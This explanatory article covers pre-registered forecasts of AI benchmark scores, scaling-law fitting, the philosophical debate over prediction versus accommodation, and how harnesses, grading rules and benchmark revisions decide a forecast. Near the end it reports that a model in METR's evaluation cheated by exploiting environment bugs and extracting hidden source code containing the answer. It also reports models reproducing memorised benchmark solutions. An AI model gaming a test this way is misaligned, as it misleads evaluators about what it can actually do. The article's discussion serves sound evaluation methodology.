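# Pre-registered forecasts of AI benchmark results: what they prove about scaling, and how to test forecasters who can influence the outcome

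## What is a pre-registered forecast of an AI benchmark result?

A pre-registered forecast of an AI benchmark result is a prediction of a test score that someone publishes, or seals with a date, before the score exists, along with the rule for judging it. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that collected such forecasts between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Of the 421 participants, 353 predicted the best score by the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems built by the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, and their median forecast was 40%. The result was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

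The match is a little luckier than it looks. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model with a reported FrontierMath score of about 24%, so the 40% combines low guesses made before the announcement with high ones made after it.

### Benchmarks, loss and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking the answers. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, has 500 software problems taken from real projects. Other benchmarks use different units, such as RE-Bench, which has seven open-ended engineering problems in machine learning. Its scale runs from 0 for the starting code to 1 for a human expert's reference solution, so a system that beats the reference solution scores above 1.

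Running a model on a benchmark requires a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and settings used for the test. The harness can greatly affect the score. The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2024, 0.61, came from a model that had 128 separate half-hour attempts at each problem, with only the best counted. Who runs the test also matters. OpenAI measured o3 at about 25% on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI's highest figure was closer to 18.7%.

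Loss is a more basic measure, and developers watch it while a model is still in training. A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a large body of text, assigning a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39.

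Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication). For the usual kind of language model, the compute C is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. For example, *About Delphi* reports that the largest Delphi model from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open, has about 25 billion parameters and was trained on about 628 billion tokens. The formula gives 9.4 × 10²² FLOP, close to the 10²³ that Marin states.

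### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's loss or score to its compute, size or training data. The basic one for loss is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss after training and C is the compute used. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026), following earlier work, identifies E with the entropy of natural text, or how unpredictable the text itself is. The coefficient A sets the size of the reducible loss, the part above E, at a given compute. The exponent a sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks as compute grows. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 10^(−a).

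Papers write the same curve in different notation. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses L(C) = aC^b + c, and *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026) uses E + A·C^α, where the exponents b and α are negative. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms gives a straight line, log(L − E) = log A − a·log C, which is why plots of scaling laws look so tidy. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the exponent a is small in many language-model experiments, which the tidy plots can hide, so very large increases in compute reduce loss only modestly.

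For example, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the formula to the Farseer family of models, whose training runs spanned roughly 10^18.4 to 10^21.6 FLOP. They set a to one sixth on theoretical grounds and obtained E = 1.52 and A = 1590.

- At C = 10²¹, inside the fitted range, C^(1/6) is 10^3.5, or about 3,162. The reducible part is 1590/3162 ≈ 0.50, and the loss is about 2.02.
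- At C = 10²⁴, C^(1/6) is 10,000. The reducible part is 0.16, and the loss is about 1.68.

So a thousand times more compute lowers the loss by about a third of a unit. The second figure is an extrapolation to a run about 250 times larger than any in the fit, and the data don't determine it. A curve with a = 0.15, E = 1.44 and A = 830 matches Liu and Gore's at both ends of the fitted range and stays within 0.015 of it in between, but it gives a loss of 1.65 at 10²⁴. Further analysis of the small runs probably couldn't tell the two curves apart, but a real training run at that size could, provided that its loss was measured under the same conditions.

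### Three claims about scaling

The claim that AI improves predictably with scale can mean any of three things, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

The narrowest claim is that loss falls predictably with compute. A forecaster can test it by predicting the final loss of an unfinished training run with a stated compute budget. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. It fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the run began, without using partial results from it. OpenAI reported that the prediction closely matched the final loss.

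The score claim is that benchmark results can also be predicted from loss or compute. This takes an extra step because accuracy may not improve smoothly. In a multiple-choice test, a model gets no credit until the right answer becomes its top choice, so its accuracy can stay near chance while the probability it gives to the right answer rises steadily. Marin sees this pattern in its Delphi models below about 10²¹ FLOP. It therefore forecasts in two stages, first extrapolating the smooth quantity from compute, then converting it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve fitted to other developers' models. OpenAI instead extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python programming problems. This quantity also seemed to follow a power law. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems.

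There are reasons to doubt that any such recipe works in general. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that no single family of formulas covers how benchmark scores respond to scale, and that averaging the loss over all tokens discards useful information. OpenAI itself reported that earlier models got worse at one task, Hindsight Neglect, as they grew, and that GPT-4 reversed the trend. A fair test of the score claim therefore specifies the benchmark as well as the compute, because a successful forecast on HumanEval is weak evidence that forecasts will succeed on a different kind of task.

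Another claim, the calendar claim, is that the best available score rises at a steady rate over time. The claim does not involve compute. Because models eventually approach the maximum score on a single benchmark, people who study this claim often use a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025*, the index combines at least four benchmark scores for each model, drawn from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. The corresponding forecast predicts the best score, or the highest index value, by a given date.

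The FrontierMath question was of this last kind. Respondents did not have to forecast the winning model's compute use or loss, so their good median forecast is evidence about the pace of the field and only very indirectly about scaling laws. The loss claim and the calendar trend can each hold without the other. If developers stopped building larger models, the loss claim could stay true while the calendar trend flattened. The best score could also keep rising through better training methods or harnesses even if loss stopped following its curve.

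### Who makes the forecasts

Developers forecast their own training runs. They know the compute, the data and the model's design, and they can train small versions of it and fit a curve to their results. Unlike other forecasters, they also control the run.

Outside researchers apply a formula to public information such as published scores, release dates and compute estimates. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses release date or compute to predict how the best AI agents will do on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) uses a model's results on standard benchmarks as its input, so it can put models from many developers on one curve.

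The remaining forecasters are people who answer surveys or enter tournaments, and they may use a formula, a hunch or both. Some are volunteers, as in the FrontierMath survey, while others compete for money. *AI forecasting one year in* describes a contest that began in 2021 with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. Its professional forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, would be 12.7% in June 2022, but the actual best score was 50.3%. Organisers also like to recruit "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reserves this term for people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on its public successor, Good Judgment Open. Both contests were about geopolitics, so the label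 does not show that someone is skilled at forecasting AI.

A careful forecaster gives a probability for each of a range of possible results, because a single number doesn't show how confident the forecaster is. These forecasts are usually summarized by percentiles. The forecaster thinks the result has a 25% chance of falling below the 25th percentile, and a 50% chance of falling below the 50th percentile, or median. Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) put the same question to users of a public forecasting site. In early 2025, the combined forecast of 15 users had a 25th percentile of 52%, a median of 65.7% and a 75th percentile of 78.5%. The eventual result of 40.7% was below all three, so the group had given less than a 25% chance to a result that low.

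An 80% interval usually runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th. A well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain the truth about four times in five over many unrelated questions. In the survey by Binksmith and colleagues, 132 people gave usable intervals for FrontierMath, and 76.5% of those intervals contained the result.

"Median" can also mean the middle answer across a group of people. The survey's 40% was the median of all the respondents' best guesses. The spread of guesses around it shows how much the respondents disagreed, which can be small even when each person is very unsure.

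### From retrospective fit to forecast

All these forecasters can check a method against results that already exist, and most published scaling curves have been checked only this way. In a retrospective fit, someone chooses and fits a curve after the results are known. Liu and Gore, for example, show that their formula describes the published losses of three model families well. When they fitted one of the three, DeepMind's Chinchilla models, they left out runs with too little training data because those runs plainly did not follow the curve. They mark the excluded points on the plot and give a sensible reason, but they chose to exclude them after seeing the data.

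A backtest is a stricter check. The researcher hides some of the known results, usually those of the latest or largest models, fits the method to the rest and compares its predictions with the hidden results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* tests its methods this way on 38 language models before forecasting future results. A backtest can expose a formula flexible enough to fit any data, but results the researcher had already seen may still have influenced the choice of formula.

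The main reason to give a pre-registered forecast more weight is that the forecaster makes it before there is a result to see. Readers can publicly check the example in *Observational Scaling Laws*, which included its predictions in its first version in 2024 and that September added results from models released since. Sealed forecasts are harder to check. OpenAI wrote that it had "registered" its HumanEval predictions before GPT-4's training was complete, but it named no public registry, so readers have to take the company's word for the date.

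Pre-registration first took hold in clinical trials, where a sponsor could otherwise test a drug against many outcomes and publish only the one that made the drug look good. The US government opened a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, and from 2005 leading medical journals required researchers to register a trial before they enrolled the first patient. Psychologists adopted the idea in the 2010s, after many well-known experiments failed to replicate. They file their plans on sites such as OSF and AsPredicted, which timestamp each plan and let its author keep it private until the study is done.

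In those fields, a researcher registers an analysis plan that covers the hypothesis, the measurements and the statistical test. The plan need not include a predicted number. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023), Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues proposed a version for machine learning. Researchers would register once before training, to fix the question, the data and the measure of success, and again before running the finished model on the test data. A pre-registered forecast of a benchmark result also records the predicted number.

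OpenAI said in 2023 that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training large models, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Survey forecasters also use the term. The AI Futures Project says in *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that its staff found it useful to "pre-register" their forecasts for 2025, and it invites the public to join them in doing so for 2026.

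## Why would a prediction made in advance count for more than a curve fitted afterwards?

Philosophers were already debating this question in the nineteenth century. "Accommodation" means building a theory to fit results that are already known. Predictivism is the view that a theory gains more support from results it predicted than from results it accommodated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), William Whewell held that a theory that predicted a surprising result had to be true, because it could not have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that fulfilled predictions impress "the ignorant vulgar" and that scientists should not give them much weight.

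A simple example supports Mill. Suppose two groups publish the same scaling law with the same coefficients, one before a large training run and one after it. Both formulas give the same loss for every future run, so any reason to trust one more than the other must lie outside the formula.

### The case that timing is irrelevant

In 1921, John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He argued that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, and that this ground makes the hypothesis stronger. A pure guess gains nothing from being made first. On this view, OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss was credible because OpenAI had derived it from a series of smaller models, and the same calculation from the same models would have been just as credible a year later.

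Colin Howson, a philosopher who agreed with Keynes, restated the point in terms of probability. Suppose two rival frameworks are equally plausible at the outset. One implies the observed result outright, while the other has an adjustable number that its supporters set to match the result. The adjusted version adds a claim to the original framework, so it starts out less probable than its rival, whatever the date of the prediction. Howson also gave a case where data strongly support a hypothesis built to fit them. Someone draws tickets from an urn many times, putting each one back, and concludes that the share of black tickets in the urn is about the same as the share drawn.

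Statisticians have a formal version of this position, the likelihood principle. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed data. Under the principle, all the evidence the data provide about two hypotheses is in the ratio of their likelihoods. Mayo (2025) rejects the principle in *Severe Testing*, where she quotes the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz's conclusion that, if it holds, it can't matter whether a hypothesis "was thought of beforehand or was introduced to explain known effects".

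### What a correct forecast reveals about the forecaster

*Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery* (Maher, 1988) defends predictivism with a thought experiment. One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary coin, reads back the results and adds that the next toss will be heads. The people Maher asked gave that last claim a chance of about one half. Another person writes down 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out exactly right. The people Maher asked were nearly certain that the hundredth would be right too, although both subjects had made the same claims and the same 99 tosses supported them.

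Correct forecasts are evidence that the forecaster has a reliable method, such as a trick coin. A guesser has about one chance in 6 × 10²⁹ of calling 99 tosses correctly. Even if only one person in a billion could foresee coin tosses, the odds after 99 correct calls would be roughly 6 × 10²⁰ to 1 that the caller was one of them. Someone who reads back the results after the tosses would get all 99 right with or without a reliable method, so those matches don't change the odds.

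Maher proved that Bayesians can give extra credit to a prediction made in advance if they count the way someone arrived at a hypothesis as part of the evidence. Many philosophers had assumed that Bayesians, who revise their probabilities according to how likely each hypothesis made the evidence, must agree with Keynes that the timing of a prediction doesn't matter. Maher's proof also shows that the advantage disappears when we already know that a method is reliable, or that it is no better than chance, because another correct prediction can't change our view of it. The first few successes of a new forecasting method should therefore raise our confidence in it the most. A correct prediction supports the whole procedure by which the forecaster chose the curve, the data and the benchmark, so a forecaster who changes the procedure loses some of that support.

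Marc Lange altered the example so that the 99 tosses alternated strictly between heads and tails. The subject who reads them back and continues the pattern then seems about as trustworthy as the one who called them in advance, because anybody can see the pattern. Similarly, when forty training runs lie on one smooth curve of loss against compute, the fit alone is a good reason to expect the forty-first run to fall near it. Benchmark trends are usually shorter and messier.

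Maher's historical evidence is Dmitri Mendeleyev's periodic table. In 1871 Mendeleyev described three undiscovered elements, and chemists were sceptical. After they found two of the three, they expected to find the third, and the Royal Society gave him a medal without waiting for it. Maher argues that going from 62 known elements to 64 cannot explain such a change of mind, so the chemists must have given special weight to the successful predictions. This support is weaker than it appears because, as Douglas and Magnus (2013) point out in *State of the field*, Mendeleyev's table also organised many facts that chemists already knew, and historians still disagree about whether this or the predictions persuaded them.

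Peter Lipton is more suspicious of scientists. He argues that a scientist who has to fit a known result may bend the theory to reach it, and may not notice how strained it has become. When supporters of phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, learned that some materials gain weight when they burn, some proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Nobody can bend a theory towards a result that does not exist yet. A perfect judge could ignore when the prediction was made and look directly for places where the theory had been bent to fit. Lipton's argument therefore assumes that scientists judge their own work imperfectly, which seems safe to assume.

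### Overfitting

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, take a position between the two camps. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it fails to guard against overfitting. A researcher overfits by fitting a curve so closely to the data that it follows random errors as well as the underlying pattern. Such a curve fits the old points well but predicts new ones badly, so a successful prediction is a sign that the forecaster did not overfit.

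In one example, Penny Predictor forms a theory from the first part of a data set and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before forming hers. If both arrive at the same theory, it deserves the same trust whichever of them proposed it. Penny's success matters when we don't know which theories they chose, or how.

When the theories are in the open, readers can check for overfitting themselves. One tool is the Akaike Information Criterion, or AIC, which Hitchcock and Sober use in this form:

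AIC = log Pr(data | best curve) − k

The first term measures how well the best curve of a given type fits the data, and k is the number of adjustable parameters in that type of curve. A higher score means the curve should be more accurate on new data. (Statistical software usually multiplies the score by −2, so that lower is better.) With natural logarithms, an extra parameter raises the score only if it makes the data more than 2.7 times as probable. As Douglas and Magnus explain the argument, prediction has no further value once we know a theory meets this standard.

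In an invented example, three training runs at 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP end with losses of 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4. The scaling law for loss passes exactly through all three points if the irreducible loss is 2.2 and each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss above that level. A parabola in the logarithm of compute also passes exactly through them. Neither fit is evidence for its curve, because each curve has three adjustable parameters and there are only three points. With those parameters now fixed, the scaling law predicts a loss of 2.3 at 10²¹ FLOP and the parabola predicts 2.4, so a fourth run could distinguish between them.

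John Worrall makes the same point about theories in general. Data used to set a theory's free parameters support the resulting version only if there is independent reason to accept the theory's core. We can use the three runs to find the exponent if we assume that loss follows a power law, but not to show that it does.

AIC penalises a curve only for k, its number of fitted parameters. If a researcher tries a power law, an S-shaped curve and a broken line, then publishes the best of them, the penalty covers only the parameters of the published curve. It doesn't account for the discarded curves or for any AI models the researcher dropped from the data.

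### Severity and the twenty curves

Mayo's own theory of evidence addresses this hidden search. Her severity requirement has two parts: a hypothesis must agree with the data, and it must be highly probable that the agreement would have been worse if the hypothesis were false. Severity measures how thoroughly a test has probed a claim, and Mayo (2018) notes in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* that a claim can be probable and still "terribly tested" by the data at hand.

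Suppose a new result matches a false curve by luck 10% of the time, and matches the true law 90% of the time (noise accounts for the misses). A researcher commits to one curve in advance, and the result matches it. This match is nine times as likely if the curve is the true law as it is if the curve is false. A reader who gave the curve a 20% chance of being the true law beforehand should now give it about 69%.

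Now suppose the researcher waits for the result, tries 20 curves and reports the one that matches best. If all 20 are false and their matches are independent, the chance that none matches is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one matches is about 88%. If one of the 20 is the true law, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹, or nearly 99%. The ratio of these chances is about 1.1 to 1, so the reported match is almost no evidence that the true law is among the 20.

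| Independent curves tried | Chance of some match if all are false | Chance of some match if one is the true law | Evidence that the law is among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 9 to 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 93% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 10 | 65% | 96% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 88% | 99% | 1.1 to 1 |

Independence is a strong assumption. Similar curves tend to match or miss together, so 20 variations on a power law might amount to only five independent tries, in which case the evidence would be about 2.3 to 1.

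Defenders of the likelihood principle will object, correctly, that the reported curve still made the result nine times as probable as a lucky false curve would have, however many others the researcher tried. But a careful Bayesian also counts the curves that missed. Suppose the reader gives a 20% chance to the claim that the law is among the 20 curves, or 1% for each. Relative to the claim that all 20 are false, each curve that matches becomes nine times as credible and each that misses becomes one-ninth as credible. If two of the 20 match, which is what luck alone would produce on average, the gains and losses cancel and the total stays at 20%.

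This calculation depends on knowing about the 18 misses. A reader who sees only the winning curve will apply the full 9 to 1 to what looks like the only candidate. So both schools have reason to ask how many curves were tried. Mayo would use the answer to discount the evidence, while the Bayesian uses it to spread the starting probability over more candidates.

Mayo also objects that a ratio compares only two hypotheses, and both may be poor. One white swan is overwhelming evidence for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but only weak evidence that the true share is 90% rather than 30%. Likewise, the 9 to 1 ratio above is evidence against curves that match only by luck, but not against a rival formula that would have given the same number.

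### The free choices in a scaling fit

Anyone who fits a scaling curve to published results has at least five things to choose.

- The functional form. A power law, an S-shaped curve and a straight line can all pass close to the same points and then diverge beyond them.
- The models to leave out. Most models are unusual in some way, and a researcher is more likely to go looking for the oddity when a model misses the curve.
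- The metric. Hofman and colleagues describe work on predicting how widely social media posts will spread. With the same data and model, a researcher could report nearly 100% accuracy at predicting whether a post would get at least 10 reposts, or explain only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts. Few posts reach 10, so the easier question is nearly trivial.
- The start date. If progress sped up partway through the record, a line that begins later will be steeper.
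- The transformation of the axes. Scores of 50%, 90% and 98.8% look like a trend running out of room. Plotted as the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, they lie on a straight line.

Three functional forms, two exclusion rules, three metrics, four start dates and two kinds of axis make 144 possible fits. Many would give similar answers, so they aren't 144 independent tries. But even an honest researcher can end up with a flattering fit by adjusting these choices until the plot looks right.

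Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how far such choices can move a result in psychology experiments on language models. Vaccaro tested for anchoring, the effect of an irrelevant number on an estimate, in 2,430 versions of an experiment that differed in the model, system prompt, question, handling of outliers and other choices. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro argues that the risk is greatest when there are many defensible versions and each is easy to try, and considers ordinary benchmark testing safer because its test sets and metrics are standard. Fitting curves to the published scores seems closer to the risky end, since a refit takes seconds and there is no standard for which models to include.

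Research on people also provides evidence. Vaccaro cites a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repeats. Preregistered studies also tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Journals' preference for positive findings explains part of this, so the figures don't isolate the effect of free choices.

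### When a fit is as good as a forecast

The argument from hidden choices implies that where there were no choices, it should not matter whether the hypothesis came before or after the data. Hitchcock and Sober give the example of a woman who measures her desk, reads 150 centimetres on the tape and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. She formed the hypothesis after seeing the data, but there would be no point in making her guess first.

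A scaling curve fitted after the results are known can be as good as a forecast if the researcher had no choices in fitting it, there are many more points than parameters, and the curve passes near all of them. For example, an older paper may have already settled the curve's form, the exclusions, the metric, the start date and the axes. A researcher who applies that recipe unchanged to newer results can get only one curve. The hard part is convincing readers that the researcher had no choices, and the easiest way is to point to a recipe that predates the results.

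A backtest also has much of the value of a prediction made in advance, and it can cover thirty benchmarks in an afternoon, whereas a forecaster may wait a year for a single result. In the earlier example, one match is worth 9 to 1 and two independent matches are worth 81 to 1, so a clean backtest across many benchmarks could easily be stronger evidence than one successful forecast.

Few backtests are entirely free of leaks, though. The crudest leak occurs when a researcher checks a method against the hidden results, dislikes the answer, adjusts the method and checks again. Hofman and colleagues warn that people do this by accident. After 20 rounds, the researcher has fitted the method to the hidden results, and the arithmetic of the 20 curves applies.

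A subtler leak can occur even if a method is tested only once, because the researcher may already know the outcome when designing it. Suppose a researcher in 2026 backtests a method on scores from after 2024. The software never touches the hidden data, but the researcher remembers how far the best FrontierMath score rose in 2025 and will not propose a formula that rules out such jumps, though a sensible person in late 2024 might have.

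Hindsight can also affect which benchmarks the researcher tests, since the ones that still come to mind in 2026 are those whose scores turned out to be interesting. It can affect the inputs too, for example if the compute estimate for a 2023 model was revised two years later. The best protection is to take a method published before the cut-off and test it unchanged on benchmarks chosen by a rule. Otherwise the researcher should at least report every method they tried.

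### Early forecasts that prove little

Making a forecast in advance doesn't make it stronger evidence if it could hardly fail. Karl Popper held that only risky predictions should count, meaning those we would expect to fail if we did not already accept the theory. Barnes, in *The Paradox of Predictivism*, imagines a psychic who makes a long and precise set of predictions about a stranger's life, all of which come true. Those predictions are impressive because they could easily have failed, unlike a vague one such as "changes at work."

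In late 2024, a forecaster could safely have predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be higher a year later. If this had a 99% chance of coming true if some scaling law held and 95% if it did not, success would favour the law by only 1.04 to 1, which is weaker evidence than the best of 20 curves fitted afterwards would provide. A forecast without a resolution rule is also weak evidence, because the forecaster can decide later what counts as a match.

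Committing publicly to a prediction can also do harm. Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation* that accommodated data are less likely to be fabricated or manipulated, because someone who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to make the data agree, while someone who builds a theory around existing data can change the theory instead. This worry is greatest when a developer forecasts its own model's score and then runs the test itself. Douglas and Magnus describe another way to cheat, in which a scientist secretly collects data, fits a theory to them and then publicly claims to predict them. A developer could do this with a model it has already tested in private, and the date on the forecast would still be genuine.

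Rubin (2025) doubts that preregistration makes it easier to judge how severe a test was, at least when researchers may depart from their plans. Each departure raises the chance of a false positive by an unknown amount, so readers still cannot tell how easily the claim could have passed. The objection seems right when a forecaster registers a score and later changes the harness or switches to a revised version of the benchmark. It is much weaker if the forecaster also registers the harness and benchmark version and sticks to them.

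## What has to be fixed in advance for the test to be fair?

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day. Someone who had forecast a score above 80% could have cited the second result to claim success, and a critic could have cited the first to call the forecast a failure. The resolution rule has to settle such disputes before anyone knows which side it will favour.

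### Harness, spending and attempts

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and scores ran from 17.5% to 62.7% with Standard and from 96.7% to 99.9% with Provider Adapter. A forecast of "above 80%" would therefore have come true at every effort level with Provider Adapter and at none with Standard. A forecast of "above 50%" would have come true with either harness if judged by the best score.

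ARC Prize considers both scores valid. It uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the other to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both, so a forecast made in the spring about "the top score on the leaderboard" would now be judged against 99.9%, even though the forecaster probably had the Standard harness in mind.

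OpenAI had noticed the problem in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Journalists then compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

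A registration should name the harness, its release number and the reasoning setting. Hardware can matter too, which is why *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes the machines used. The Center checked its setup by reproducing scores that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

A spending limit can also decide the verdict. A cap of $20,000 for the whole ARC-AGI-3 run would have ruled out all six of Astra's Standard runs, the cheapest of which cost $26,098, and let in four of the six Provider Adapter runs. In an earlier case, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet reported that o3 had scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark in a configuration with 172 times the compute (quoted in Willison, 2024). Users of Manifold, a site for trading on the answers to questions, had been trading on when a method would reach 85%. The market's creator had set a limit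 of roughly $10,000 on running costs, and a trader argued that o3's score didn't count because it was far over the limit. The creator had also admitted that it was unclear how to treat private models with no known price.

The number of attempts needs a limit as well. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any one try, and the tries are independent, it will score about 30% with one attempt and about 83% if the tester counts the best of five. In its tests on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, $300 and 72 hours.

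### What counts as a success

Two people who agree on every detail of a run can still score it differently. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) presents 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours and have about 27 checkpoints each on average. With a limit of 500 steps, the best configuration of Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of the tasks but earned a partial score of 54.8%. A forecast of "above 50%" would therefore be correct only if it referred to the partial score.

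*RSIAgent* (2026) gives the two formulas, where s is the score on a task, from 0 to 1, and N is the number of tasks:

Partial = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

An agent that reached 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would score 96% on the first and zero on the second. The number of tasks, N, also has to be set in advance. *RSIAgent* uses the release of 8 August 2026 and only the 82 tasks that run offline. One of those had no valid score because its setup failed, and the paper counts it as zero. Leaving it out would be just as defensible, and a single task is worth 1.2 percentage points, which is enough to change the outcome of a close forecast.

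Cheating can make a much larger difference. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

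| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A forecast of "more than 24 hours" fails in the first row and succeeds in the other two. Adopting METR's standard rule in advance would formally decide the outcome, although 24 hours lies well inside the interval in the first row. But METR also said it didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so the forecaster needs a further rule for cases where the publisher doesn't consider its own figure robust.

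Graders make mistakes as well. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% of the failures the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. If 10.7% of a model's recorded failures should have been passes, a recorded score of 60% should be about 64%. The true correction could be smaller or even negative, because Dong and colleagues did not look for undeserved passes. The simplest rule is that the official grader's verdict stands unless the benchmark's publisher corrects it before the deadline. Otherwise the losing side will look only for grading errors that help its case.

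### When the benchmark changes

On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Corrected scores did not exist until 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that the new version fixed 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the old set. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in mathematical ability, but an unchanged model can also score higher because the answer key has been corrected.

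The errors had put a ceiling on the old scores. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI assumes that 43% of the old problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, and rescales the scores so that the highest possible one becomes 100%. That puts the old ceiling at about 57%, so a forecast of "above 60%" on the old version had almost no chance of being right, however good the models became. The same rescaling turns the 40.7% score at the end of the 2025 survey into about 71%. The respondents' median of 40% was still an accurate forecast of the number they were asked about. It looks less impressive as a forecast of the models' mathematical ability, because respondents could not have known how much the faulty problems would lower the score.

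Publishers also change the way they calculate scores. After trading had begun on Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, ARC Prize replaced the second-best human player with the median player as its standard for each level, and raised the maximum score per level from 100% to 115%. These changes altered scores by only about half a percentage point. The market's creator would have preferred the original rules but could not apply them, because ARC Prize does not publish the results on its private games. The creator of Manifold's *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?* wrote in advance that the bar would stay at 85% even if the organisers moved theirs. A market's creator can fix a threshold this way, but not a scoring method if only the publisher can compute the score.

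Sometimes a publisher stops trusting a benchmark altogether. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

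GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a detail that the tests required but the problem statement did not mention. That detail had appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions. Past a certain point, a higher score on SWE-bench Verified may therefore reflect better memory of the answers.

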